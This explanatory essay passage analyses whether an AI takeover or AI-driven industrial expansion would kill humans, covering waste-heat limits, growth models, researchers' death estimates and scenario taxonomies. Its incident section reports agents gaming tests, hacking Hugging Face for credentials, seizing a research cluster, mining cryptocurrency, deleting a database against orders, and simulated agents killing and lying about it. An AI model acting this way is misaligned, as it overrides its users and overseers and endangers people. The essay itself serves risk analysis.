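| 72% | 42 °C | 283 | 60 | 12 |

A cruder calculation that ignores the atmosphere gives 0.6 and 6 degrees for the top two rows. Real warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The oceans would delay some of the warming.

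Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate that 12 degrees of warming would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At around 42 degrees, the planet could start losing its water to space. One set of models suggests that a rapid rise of only 6 degrees could make ecosystems collapse. If energy use doubled every year, it would take about three years to go from warming that people could probably live with to warming that would kill crops across much of the world.

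An AI would have its own reasons to limit the heat, because hot surroundings make chips harder to cool and power stations less efficient. But a data centre with a bigger cooling system could keep running in air so hot and humid that sweat can't cool the skin, which kills a person within hours. The AI's own interests would therefore protect people only if they gave it reason to stop the heat from rising before it reached a lethal level.

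Ground-based solar power differs because most of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. Panels add heat because they are darker than the surface they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, panels that absorb all the sunlight and turn it all into electricity add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they supply, compared with a full watt from fusion. Real panels can add more. If panels on pale desert sand turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity but absorb an extra quarter of it, they add 1.25 watts of heat per watt of electricity, though they would add much less on dark ground.

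If perfectly black panels covered the whole planet, the formula gives about 27 degrees of warming. That is an upper limit for solar power, and fusion has no such limit. Solar power would harm people mainly by taking land, since they would lose their fields long before warming reached that level, while fusion on a huge scale would harm them mainly through heat.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that if all energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, about the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in about 67 years. At 1 per cent growth, this would take 1,000 years. Fuel wouldn't run out first, because the oceans hold enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, to last nearly 150 years at 15 per cent growth.

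The 67-year estimate depends on applying AI's growth rate to all human energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity in 2024 at 1.5 per cent, which is the International Energy Agency's figure for all data centres. Electricity is only part of the energy that people use. If data centres alone grew by 15 per cent a year from their 2024 level, they would take about 72 years to reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight, instead of 29, and a little over a century to boil the planet. Starting from a figure about 400 times smaller adds roughly 40 years to each estimate.

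Nachtrieb and Smith leave climate change out of their model and acknowledge that expensive electricity or more efficient chips might slow AI's growth. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit if industry moved into space, as their paper recommends. The arithmetic is still easy to check, but it is doubtful whether such growth would last for decades.

### How fast AI-run industry could grow

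An economy run entirely by AI and robots might grow faster than 15 per cent a year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each one owns. He assumed that robots did all the work using 2017 production methods, and that the economy put all its output into expansion. Under these assumptions, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

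The economy grows far more slowly now because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would have no workers to run them. An AI in control would have neither problem. Minerals wouldn't limit growth much, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Oil would run short, but Binder finds that an economy without fossil fuels could still double in about two years.

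Growth would start more slowly, because someone has to build the first robots and automated factories. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. If all energy use followed that path and kept doubling every two years, it would reach 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 14 years and 10 per cent in about 20.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that output could double every few years or even every few months. They note that a fruit fly population can double its total weight in less than a week, which shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. This is weaker evidence about factories, because fruit flies grow on ready-made food, while a robot economy has to start with ore.

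They also estimate that people could use 100 times as much energy as now by capturing the sunlight on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts. This would leave plenty of room for everyone else, but the estimate assumes 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and no losses. At the average of 185 watts, with panels that convert a fifth of the light, a hundredfold increase would take about 54 million square kilometres. That is more than the area of all the world's farms and pastures, or about 15 per cent of the oceans. An AI could put most of the panels at sea, but it would need some reason to go to the trouble.

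Machines may also take much longer to master physical work than mental work. Some things people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are hard for machines, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. In a numerical example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computers can take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work only after 92.

The 92-year estimate is weak evidence. The example assumes the world's AI computing capacity starts at 10^22 operations a year, which is less than a single modern AI chip can do. Starting from 10^21 operations a second, the figure Restrepo cites for all the world's computers, would shorten the wait to about 17 years. But the example automates the work of only half a million people, and replacing everyone would take far more computing power. Even so, slow progress in robotics would prolong an AI's dependence on people.

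### What it would cost to spare people

In a comment on Soares's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that an AI expanding as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people incidentally. He thought climate damage from rapid industrial growth was a much more plausible cause than a Dyson sphere. But he objected that Soares hadn't asked how much the AI would gain by letting this happen.

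Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and that killing people would increase its eventual resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) makes similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He expects the delay to be probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and to reduce what the AIs could eventually control by well under a billionth.

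The figures are so small because they are relative to all the resources the AI could ever reach, including those in other galaxies. Delay matters on that scale because the expansion of the universe steadily carries distant galaxies out of reach. Toby Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the part of the universe we could ever affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, so a month's delay would put about one part in 60 billion out of reach.

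Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt derives the one-month delay, and it may be too short. Suppose the AI's industry doubles every year and stops growing on Earth when its energy use reaches 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, instead of 10 per cent. It gives up a little over three doublings, so its expansion into space might fall more than three years behind. Even then, it would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

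Yudkowsky may also have underestimated how much sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth. Because the Earth moves around the Sun, collectors fixed in place would have to leave a whole ring open, about 100,000 times larger than the gap he considered. But collectors could tilt or change orbit to let the light through, and even the full ring would take only about 0.004 per cent of one star's output. The claim that sparing humanity would use few of an AI's resources holds up well for a patient AI that can leave the solar system.

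If so, Christiano argues, even the AI's slightest preference about people would outweigh the resources it could get by killing them. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that to preserve the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, and to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. By this reasoning, Arnault is a poor model for the AI, because even a person who refuses one stranger's request usually spends more than a billionth of their wealth on passing whims.

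An AI could also have a slight preference against keeping people alive. If it mildly disliked them, or preferred the Earth as one giant data centre, killing them would take as few resources as sparing them.

### Whether an AI would care even slightly

Soares replied that he meant only to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. Christiano largely accepts that such an AI would kill people. The two disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent.

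Soares argues that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it fully, if the care has to last as the AI becomes more capable and reflects on its goals. The AI may instead learn to value something that only resembles human welfare. For example, an AI that learned to value expressions of gratitude would treat people well while they were the best source of gratitude, but with enough power it could build something that expressed more gratitude than people do.

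He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but that it might then keep an improved imitation instead of actual humans. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering.

Christiano thinks preferences form too messily for anyone to be confident that an AI's preferences would leave people out altogether. An AI would have come from human civilisation and interacted with it extensively, and there are many ways it could end up caring a little about that civilisation. He could see putting the chance that it would care at 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

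Greenblatt puts it at about 85 per cent, but he includes outside incentives as well as the AI's own preferences. For example, an AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would trade for them. A commenter on his notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls human extinction "overwhelmingly more likely".

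No one can measure how much a future AI would care about people. Soares's argument seems stronger as a warning that an AI would care about the wrong thing than as a reason to expect it not to care at all. Humans have many weak attachments that nobody designed and that have survived much reflection. But humans didn't acquire them the way an AI acquires its goals, and a weak attachment to people's welfare would keep people alive only if it were directed fairly precisely at living people.

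### When slight care is not enough

An impatient AI might refuse to wait. If it values next year's resources 10 per cent less than this year's, it loses nearly 1 per cent of everything it hopes to gain by waiting a month, hundreds of millions of times more than a patient AI would lose. An AI that cared only slightly about people wouldn't accept that loss. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over, especially if a takeover were slow, and would be more willing to accept a deal from people. This makes a takeover by an impatient AI less likely, but impatience could still develop for other reasons, such as wanting to finish a project on Earth by a certain date.

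Competition could make delay a disadvantage even for patient AIs. If two AIs each control an economy that doubles every year, and one pauses for a month to protect farmland, it ends up about 6 per cent smaller than its rival. That gap might decide who wins a war or a race to claim the resources of space. Even if both AIs would prefer a world with people in it, they might still destroy the farmland because neither can trust the other to hold back.

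Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to protect the Earth and checking that everyone complied, and they might be better than governments at making such agreements. But they would need to agree early, and the agreement would have to cover any AI willing to defect. Humans would also depend on an agreement they were not party to.

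An AI might also neglect a very small goal. Someone who would gladly pay a penny to save a frog may still mow long grass without checking it for frogs. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at pursuing small priorities that need few resources and have little to do with their other work, because even these take attention and planning. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would want people to survive and never arrange it. An AI able to run an industrial expansion could presumably assign a few copies of itself to the job. But it would have to do so before the damage was irreversible, and with yearly doubling it would have less than a decade.

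Overall, he estimates a 70 per cent or so chance that an AI would care slightly about people and that this would be enough to prevent most deaths from industrial expansion. That figure doesn't cover deaths in the takeover itself, when an AI that cared only slightly about people would still kill them if doing so noticeably improved its chance of winning.

### Shelters or a living planet

An AI that wanted people to survive wouldn't necessarily preserve the Earth. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, a shelter less than that, and brain scans perhaps only a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about people might therefore choose the scans, which many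 people would regard as death. Greenblatt counts scanning as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection.

Which choice takes the fewest resources also depends on when the AI makes it. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. If indoor farms turned 1 per cent of their electricity into food, feeding one person would take 10 kilowatts, and feeding eight billion would take 8 × 10^13 watts, four times what humanity uses now. An AI economy using 10 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs could feed them with less than 1 per cent of its supply.

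However, the shelters would have to be ready before the fields failed, when the AI had much less energy to spare. During those years, leaving people their farmland and building elsewhere would take far fewer resources than sheltering them. Later, as land became more valuable to the AI and electricity more plentiful, it could save resources by moving people indoors.

A shelter could also be very small. Producing food for ten thousand people would take about 100 megawatts, as much as a single large data centre uses today. If the AI cared only that the human species continued, a shelter of this size might satisfy it, even if nearly everyone else died. The survivors would depend on the AI to maintain the shelter, and on a planet too hot to farm, they would have nowhere to go if it stopped.

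## Experiments and incidents with present AI agents

Researchers have watched AI agents compete for scarce resources in simulations, and companies have caught agents taking computing power and data they had not been given. No existing AI could cover the Earth in solar panels, so nobody has seen how an AI that could would treat the people in its way.

### Killing for energy in a simulated world

In the 1990s, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built Sugarscape, a simulated world in which simple agents move around a grid and gather food. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used language models to control the agents in a similar world. An agent lost energy every turn, gained 50 units by moving onto a food source, and died when its energy ran out. It could give energy to a neighbour, spend 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and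 take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to try to survive.

When up to 60 agents shared a grid where food grew back, the ones running GPT-4o often gave energy away and occasionally attacked other agents. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In another test, an agent had orders to fetch treasure that lay past a patch of deadly poison.

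| Model | Attacked when there was no food | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |

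One agent sent its victim the message "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." It also claimed in its notes that the other agent had attacked first. With no food on the grid, killing could keep an agent alive for only about 20 more turns.

The percentages are based on very few trials, and the published averages imply six for each model. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when the instructions added that it was a player in a simulation game. If that added sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

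Masumori and Ikegami's results give reason to doubt their view that the models picked up a survival instinct from human writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials, yet it crossed the poison every time it was ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross, but it never attacked, and it gave energy away in five out of six trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also never attacked in this test, so larger models were not always more aggressive, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

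The test is also a poor model of a resource-competing AI. The victim's energy was the only food left, so the attacker was closer to a predator than to a competitor driving its rival off the land. The victims were other AI agents, and the instructions listed killing as one of the available actions. A language model that plays a starving character may just be continuing a familiar kind of story. If calling the test a game really did change GPT-4o's behaviour, we don't know whether the version with or without that label better predicts what it would do in a real shortage.

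### Overcrowding without attacks

In Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents, most of them running different small language models, repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource without knowing how many agents it could serve. They had no way to attack one another, but they overloaded the resource if too many tried to use it at once.

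Johnson compared how often simple and more sophisticated groups of agents overloaded a shared resource. In the sophisticated groups, the agents ran different models, adjusted to past wins and losses, and in one version formed factions. These groups almost never overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about 60 per cent of the agents, but they overloaded it more often than the simplest group when it could serve fewer than about half. When it could serve only one agent, the group with factions overloaded it 91.5 per cent of the time.

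The simplest group had an advantage, though, because Johnson built the number of places into its agents' rule, while the sophisticated agents had to guess it. Each simple agent tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With one place and seven agents, this limits overloads to about 26 per cent of rounds.

Johnson also reports that some agents benefited from the shortage, winning 84 per cent of rounds when there was only one place. But most of those wins came from holding back, which counted as a win whenever the other agents overloaded the resource.

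In a separate test that Johnson cites, larger commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse at this game than the small ones. His example of the danger is a hospital ward where monitors and drug pumps share a wireless channel. If the devices overload the channel, an urgent alarm may arrive late and a patient could die, although no device attacked anyone. The simulation makes it plausible that clever agents could cause this kind of incidental killing. How often they would do so depends on the rules, and a real ward would have different rules from the game, which gives equal rewards for using the resource and holding back.

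### Agents that missed a hazard

Outside simulations, most of the harm that AI agents have done has looked like carelessness. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incident reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and judged 199 suitable for study. Of these, 72 incidents had caused real-world harm, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. The most common harm was lost data. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

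Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, and for most of them made a second version that left out only the suspected cause. In the Replit case, one version had a routine software test that would wipe the live database, and the other had a test that used a temporary copy. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five current models repeated the harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the suspected cause present, and in at most 1 per cent of runs without it.

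A warning that named the hazard and its consequence made all five models safer, and cut the harm rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2 per cent. With an equally long note that didn't mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83 and 98 per cent, presumably because these trials used cases that the models usually got wrong. So the agents mostly caused harm because they didn't notice the hazard. That is good news about present agents, but we can infer little from it about an AI that competes with humans for resources, which could recognise the harm and cause it anyway.

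The number of suitable incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. People used agents much more in 2026, and journalists wrote about them more, so the rise doesn't show that agents became more dangerous.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

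According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials without human direction. Hugging Face told The Record early on that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. There are no known deaths from the attack.

The best evidence about motive is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed the scoring program would detect this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

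Of 100 agents that joined at the height of the attack, 97 gave this as a reason, and 66 showed a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials. An AI system assigned these labels, and METR didn't check them in detail. If the labels are roughly right, the 66 agents fit the prediction of instrumental convergence, since credentials would be useful for almost any task. But the attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scoring program never made the check they feared.

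Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report on the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway because they thought it would help them and the other agents. The attack was theft, which Omohundro's website listed among the means of getting resources, along with trade and murder. A warning might not have stopped the agents, because they already knew the attack was wrong.

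The agents also did damage just by using too much of a resource, in two small cases of exploitative competition. On 4 July, before the attack, they used an internal OpenAI service so heavily that it crashed. Later, one agent complained that another's work on Hugging Face's servers was blocking its own and that requests to pause had gone unanswered.

Nothing in the attack resembled the killings in the simulated world. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest, occasionally under pressure from other agents. When Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July, some waited for access to return, and one told the others that its credentials no longer worked. METR describes no retaliation. But other agents looked for resources elsewhere, going back to breaking into OpenAI's own network and taking control of a research cluster there by 19 July.

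One unreleased model did most of the damage in the attack, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the first step towards one doesn't take an unusual model. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from another company, and gave half of them a task that couldn't be finished without help. Of those 35, 11 asked for help on a message board that nobody had told them to use. In a later version that banned messages between agents, 39 of 50 still posted. Neither version involved an attack, which an offline test couldn't safely recreate.

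### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

In a clearer case of competition for a resource, a team backed by the Chinese company Alibaba found an agent called ROME using their hardware to mine cryptocurrency during its training. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the mining, which earns digital money by running calculations, took computing power away from the training and raised its cost. ROME's task didn't include or require mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a faulty setting, then matched the timing of the security alerts to the agent's actions. Again, there are no known deaths or injuries.

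Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to warnings about instrumental convergence. The connection is natural, but it assumes the agent wanted money for something. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which doesn't settle whether it did. A model trained on large amounts of code might also start mining with no plan for the proceeds, because it has seen similar commands many times. The account comes from the developers alone, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

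Whatever its motive, the agent took computing power from the developers but showed no sign of wanting to harm them. They could stop it as soon as they understood what was happening.

### Electricity, water and homes

On a much larger scale, AI already competes with people for electricity, though only through the companies that run it. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity, and much of that ran ordinary services such as email and video. Their share is far higher in places where they cluster, such as Ireland, where they used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024.

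Data centres have raised electricity bills for some households in the eastern United States. PJM, a grid operator there, pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people the grid serves, although businesses bear part of it. Analysts expected the higher payments to add about $16 a month to the average household bill in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland.

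Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand tended to lower average electricity prices in American states between 2019 and 2024, because it spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Households lose out mainly when demand grows faster than anyone can build power stations and lines.

Data centres' water use is also small nationally but can be large locally. American data centres used about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

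Competition for grid connections can affect where people live. In 2022, the Greater London Authority warned developers that new homes in parts of west London might have to wait until 2035 for enough electricity, largely because data centres had already reserved so much of it. The data centre companies had applied first for the cables' limited capacity, and they had nothing against the people who needed those homes. Officials later found ways to let many of the smaller housing projects go ahead.

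By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand in Texas, over twice the record peak on the state's main grid. Many of those projects will probably never be built. Texas paused data-centre connections in August 2026, and a 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency.

Such rules can save lives. In February 2021, a winter storm shut down power stations and millions of Texans lost power. State officials counted 246 deaths, many of them from cold. Data centres didn't cause that shortage, but in a future one it would matter a great deal whether they or homes lost power first.

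Companies choose the sites for these buildings, sign the contracts and pay for the electricity, mostly to sell services to other people, so the AI inside isn't an independent competitor. Voters and regulators can make the companies wait, charge them more or turn off their buildings, as Texas has shown. The higher bills and delayed homes are therefore good evidence that competition for electricity can hurt people without any hostility, but we can learn little from them about an AI that no regulator could turn off.

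### What changes with more capable agents

The lack of known deaths at Hugging Face and in the mining case is mostly due to what the agents could reach. An agent that confuses two databases destroys records, but the same kind of mistake could kill a patient if the agent controlled a hospital's drug pumps. The agents in these two cases also had nothing obvious to gain from anyone's death, so we can't tell whether they would have held back if a death had benefited them. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something much worse under other circumstances.

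More capable models will probably have fewer accidents. Wang and colleagues ran 63 of their replications on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, which caused harm in 12 per cent of runs, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the other five models on the same cases. In another 23 replications, only older or weaker models were fooled. If an AI killed people only because it didn't notice them, greater intelligence would be a large part of the solution.

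But the agents at Hugging Face did notice, and their skill let them do more damage. If a system understands the harm it is doing and carries on, understanding it better won't make the system safer. The system might, however, get better at recognising tests and behave well only during them.

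## Scenario studies and estimates of deaths by cause

No AI has yet had the means to kill everyone, so studies of how one might do it rely on invented scenarios and personal estimates of the odds. Several distinguish deliberate killing from killing as a side effect, which makes them the most direct, though speculative, comparison available between a hostile AI and one that competes with humans for resources.

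### Sorting extinctions by intent

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. It classifies each scenario by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether that was a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI.

In one example of unintentional omnicide, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all paid work and come to outnumber human voters. Farmland then earns more when used for solar panels and machinery than for crops, so farms close in one region after another. Some regions also fill with pollution that poisons people but not machines. Within a few years after farming ends, most of the remaining people have starved or died of other side effects.

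This scenario takes the example of the solar farm outbidding the wheat farmer to its conclusion. It is plausible as economics but less so as politics. The robots are patient listeners that have pledged their earnings to charity, and they could presumably feed everyone with a small part of what they produce. Critch and Tsimerman write that the moral case for saving people has little political influence by then, but they don't explain why it would fail to persuade robots like these.

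The machines in the story also deliberately kill people who try to regain control by force, treating them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman still classify the omnicide as unintentional, because most people die of hunger. But under a rule they borrow from the law on murder, an omnicide counts as intentional if someone means to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies as a result. If the rebels could have saved the farms, the famine arguably resulted from killing the rebels, which would make the omnicide intentional.

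Their example of omnicide by an AI blurs the line between hostility and competition in the opposite direction. A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a more capable system's code, and the two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. Much of humanity dies in a war between people who accept the new rulers and people who don't. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs have built an economy that doesn't need people. The AIs then harvest the biosphere, people included, for building materials and fuel. This killing is deliberate and therefore hostile, but the AIs do it because they want materials, just as a resource-competing AI would.

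In the other three stories, humans intend to kill. Countries program their drones to strike back automatically when a rival crosses a set limit, and each strike sets off a larger one. A robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal disease after preparing a vaccine for its staff. A small group uses a simulated world to rehearse murdering everyone until the plan works.

Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling births because killing is more sudden and so more urgent to prevent. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes the most plausible way a law-abiding competitor could reduce humanity to very few people.

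### Accidents, and whose intention counts

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sorts scenarios by what goes wrong. None of the following failures requires an AI that hates people. An AI might pursue goals its developers did not intend, or follow the instructions of someone who wants to do harm. An organisation might divide responsibility so finely that nobody deals with a danger, or competing developers might each cut back on safety to avoid falling behind.

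They call harm accidental when the people who built or used the system didn't intend it. If an AI deliberately killed everyone because its developers had given it a badly chosen goal, that would be an accident by this definition, but Critch and Tsimerman would call it intentional omnicide by an AI. Saying that AI might wipe out humanity by accident therefore leaves open whether the AI would be trying to kill people.

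Such an accident can happen even when the system works well. Suppose an AI chooses whatever course of action scores highest, and each score differs from the designers' own valuation by at most ε. Sienicki and Sienicki show that the chosen course is then worth at most 2ε less to the designers than the best one available. So small errors in the goal do limited harm, but the error has to be small for every course open to the AI, including those nobody has tested. An AI scored on electricity output might do exactly what its designers want in every trial. If it later became able to cover the world's farmland with solar panels, it would score that course very highly, even though the designers would consider it terrible.

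Even a disaster on that scale might leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an argument for extinction has to explain what happens to them, since people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Their reasoning comes down to simple multiplication:

chance of extinction = chance of the catastrophe × (1 − Q)

Q is the chance that at least some people survive if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening and Q is 95 per cent, the chance that it happens and kills everyone is 1 per cent. They don't estimate Q or the chance of the catastrophe.

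The formula helps distinguish the two threats. A hostile AI and a resource-competing AI might be equally likely to kill billions, but Q would be lower for an AI that searched for survivors. For a competitor, Q would depend on how much of the planet it altered. If it took only the best farmland, some people could live in the hills. If it heated the Earth until the oceans boiled, nobody could survive outside a shelter, even if the AI never searched for them.

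### Where hostility could come from

An AI might kill people because someone told it to. Most people who order killings want their own side to live, which partly limits the danger unless the person giving the order wants humanity extinct. For example, a company that orders the release of a pathogen but has a vaccine for its staff is trying to leave survivors, even if it fails.

Christiano estimates an 11 per cent chance that most people die because of an AI takeover. He estimates another 9 per cent chance that most people die for other reasons around the time that powerful AI arrives, such as more destructive war or terrorism.

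Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, reasons that an AI might also develop preferences specifically about people, because people feature so heavily in its training. Those preferences needn't involve hatred. For example, an AI seeking approval might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. Greenblatt counts this as killing them if it turns them into very different people without their informed consent.

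He thinks such aims would seldom lead to mass death, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably come to want something less specific than a certain condition for the people alive now. He also mentions that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat, perhaps because another party had paid it to, and that this could leave them worse off than dead.

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, Levin suggests a less calculating kind of hostility. He argues that when present AI systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious character, and that a far more capable system might do the same and attack everyone at great risk to itself. His claim that this is usually what happens is doubtful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mistaken about how OpenAI would score them, but they planned the attack to get something they wanted.

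An AI can show instrumental hostility without hating people or being ordered to harm them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might seriously threaten the first even if people themselves did not. He thinks killing people would be easier for the existing AI than protecting everything it builds against a rival, or than watching people closely enough to stop them from building one.

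Commenters on the essay suggested less lethal ways to remove the danger people pose to an AI. The AI could confiscate the advanced chips that people would need, which it would probably want anyway. It could also wreck their technology, but many would die because most of the world's eight billion people depend on long supply chains for food. Christiano added that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could make people almost harmless with less than a trillionth of its resources.

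These replies are convincing for an AI that is firmly in control, but less so for one that has only just gained an advantage over people. Such an AI would have few resources to spare for guarding people, who would still have chips, weapons and engineers. Competing animals mostly kill rivals weaker than themselves, whereas an AI would have the strongest reason to kill people while they could still stop it.

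Christiano expects that a weak AI might kill people during a takeover, either to carry out a threat meant to make them back down or because it found no other way to be sure of winning. Greenblatt likewise expects more deaths if the AIs are less powerful. He also thinks that if there are many rogue AIs, at least one is more likely to benefit from causing mass death, for example by starting a pandemic. But an AI might spare people because it temporarily needed human allies.

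A war between AIs could endanger people who weren't a threat to either side. An AI that feared falling behind its enemy might strip the land people live on rather than take the time to build elsewhere, which would be resource competition under time pressure. If it bombed a city because people there were repairing its enemy's power stations, it would be instrumentally hostile.

### Greenblatt's estimates by cause

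Unlike most others, Greenblatt gave a separate estimate for each cause. His estimates all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over or are doing so. He counts an outcome as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
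| An active wish to kill people | 8% | 4% | No estimate |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | No estimate | 5% | About 25% |
| All causes | No estimate | About 25% | About 50% |

The expected share is an average over all possible outcomes. An even chance that everyone dies and the certain death of half of humanity would both give 50 per cent.

His 25 per cent figure for industrial expansion starts from a 70 per cent chance that an AI would care slightly about people and that this would be enough. He lowers the remaining 30 per cent to 25 because an AI might care about people a lot or not want to expand quickly.

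The extinction estimates roughly add up to his total of 25 per cent. Industrial expansion contributes 15 percentage points, an active wish to kill contributes 4, and the takeover contributes about 4 (5 per cent of the remaining 85), which makes about 23.

Whether hostility or industrial expansion is the greater threat depends on how one classifies deaths during the takeover. Killing people to win or keep power is instrumental hostility, so most of those deaths count as deaths from hostility. Hostility then accounts for about 8 percentage points of extinction risk and industrial expansion for 15, but the two are nearly equal in expected deaths. The takeover kills about 21 per cent of people on average (25 per cent in the 85 per cent of cases where expansion doesn't cause extinction), and an active wish to kill adds perhaps 4 to 8 percentage points. Industrial expansion kills about 30 per cent.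 These figures sum to more than 50 per cent because the causes overlap.

The answer would be very different if only an active wish to kill counted as hostile. Hostility would then contribute 4 points of extinction risk and everything else 19. Because this split depends on the chosen definition, it isn't strong evidence that indifference is the greater danger.

Greenblatt's category of industrial expansion includes incidental deaths, such as those from boiling oceans, but also AIs killing people who mildly get in the way. Counting those killings as hostile would narrow the gap in extinction risk between industrial expansion and hostility, and might well make hostility the larger source of expected deaths.

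A bigger problem is that a cause can kill more people just because it is more common. Cars kill far more people than tigers do, even though meeting a tiger is more dangerous. Greenblatt thinks few AIs would actively want people dead, so the estimate of deaths from that cause is small however dangerous such an AI would be.

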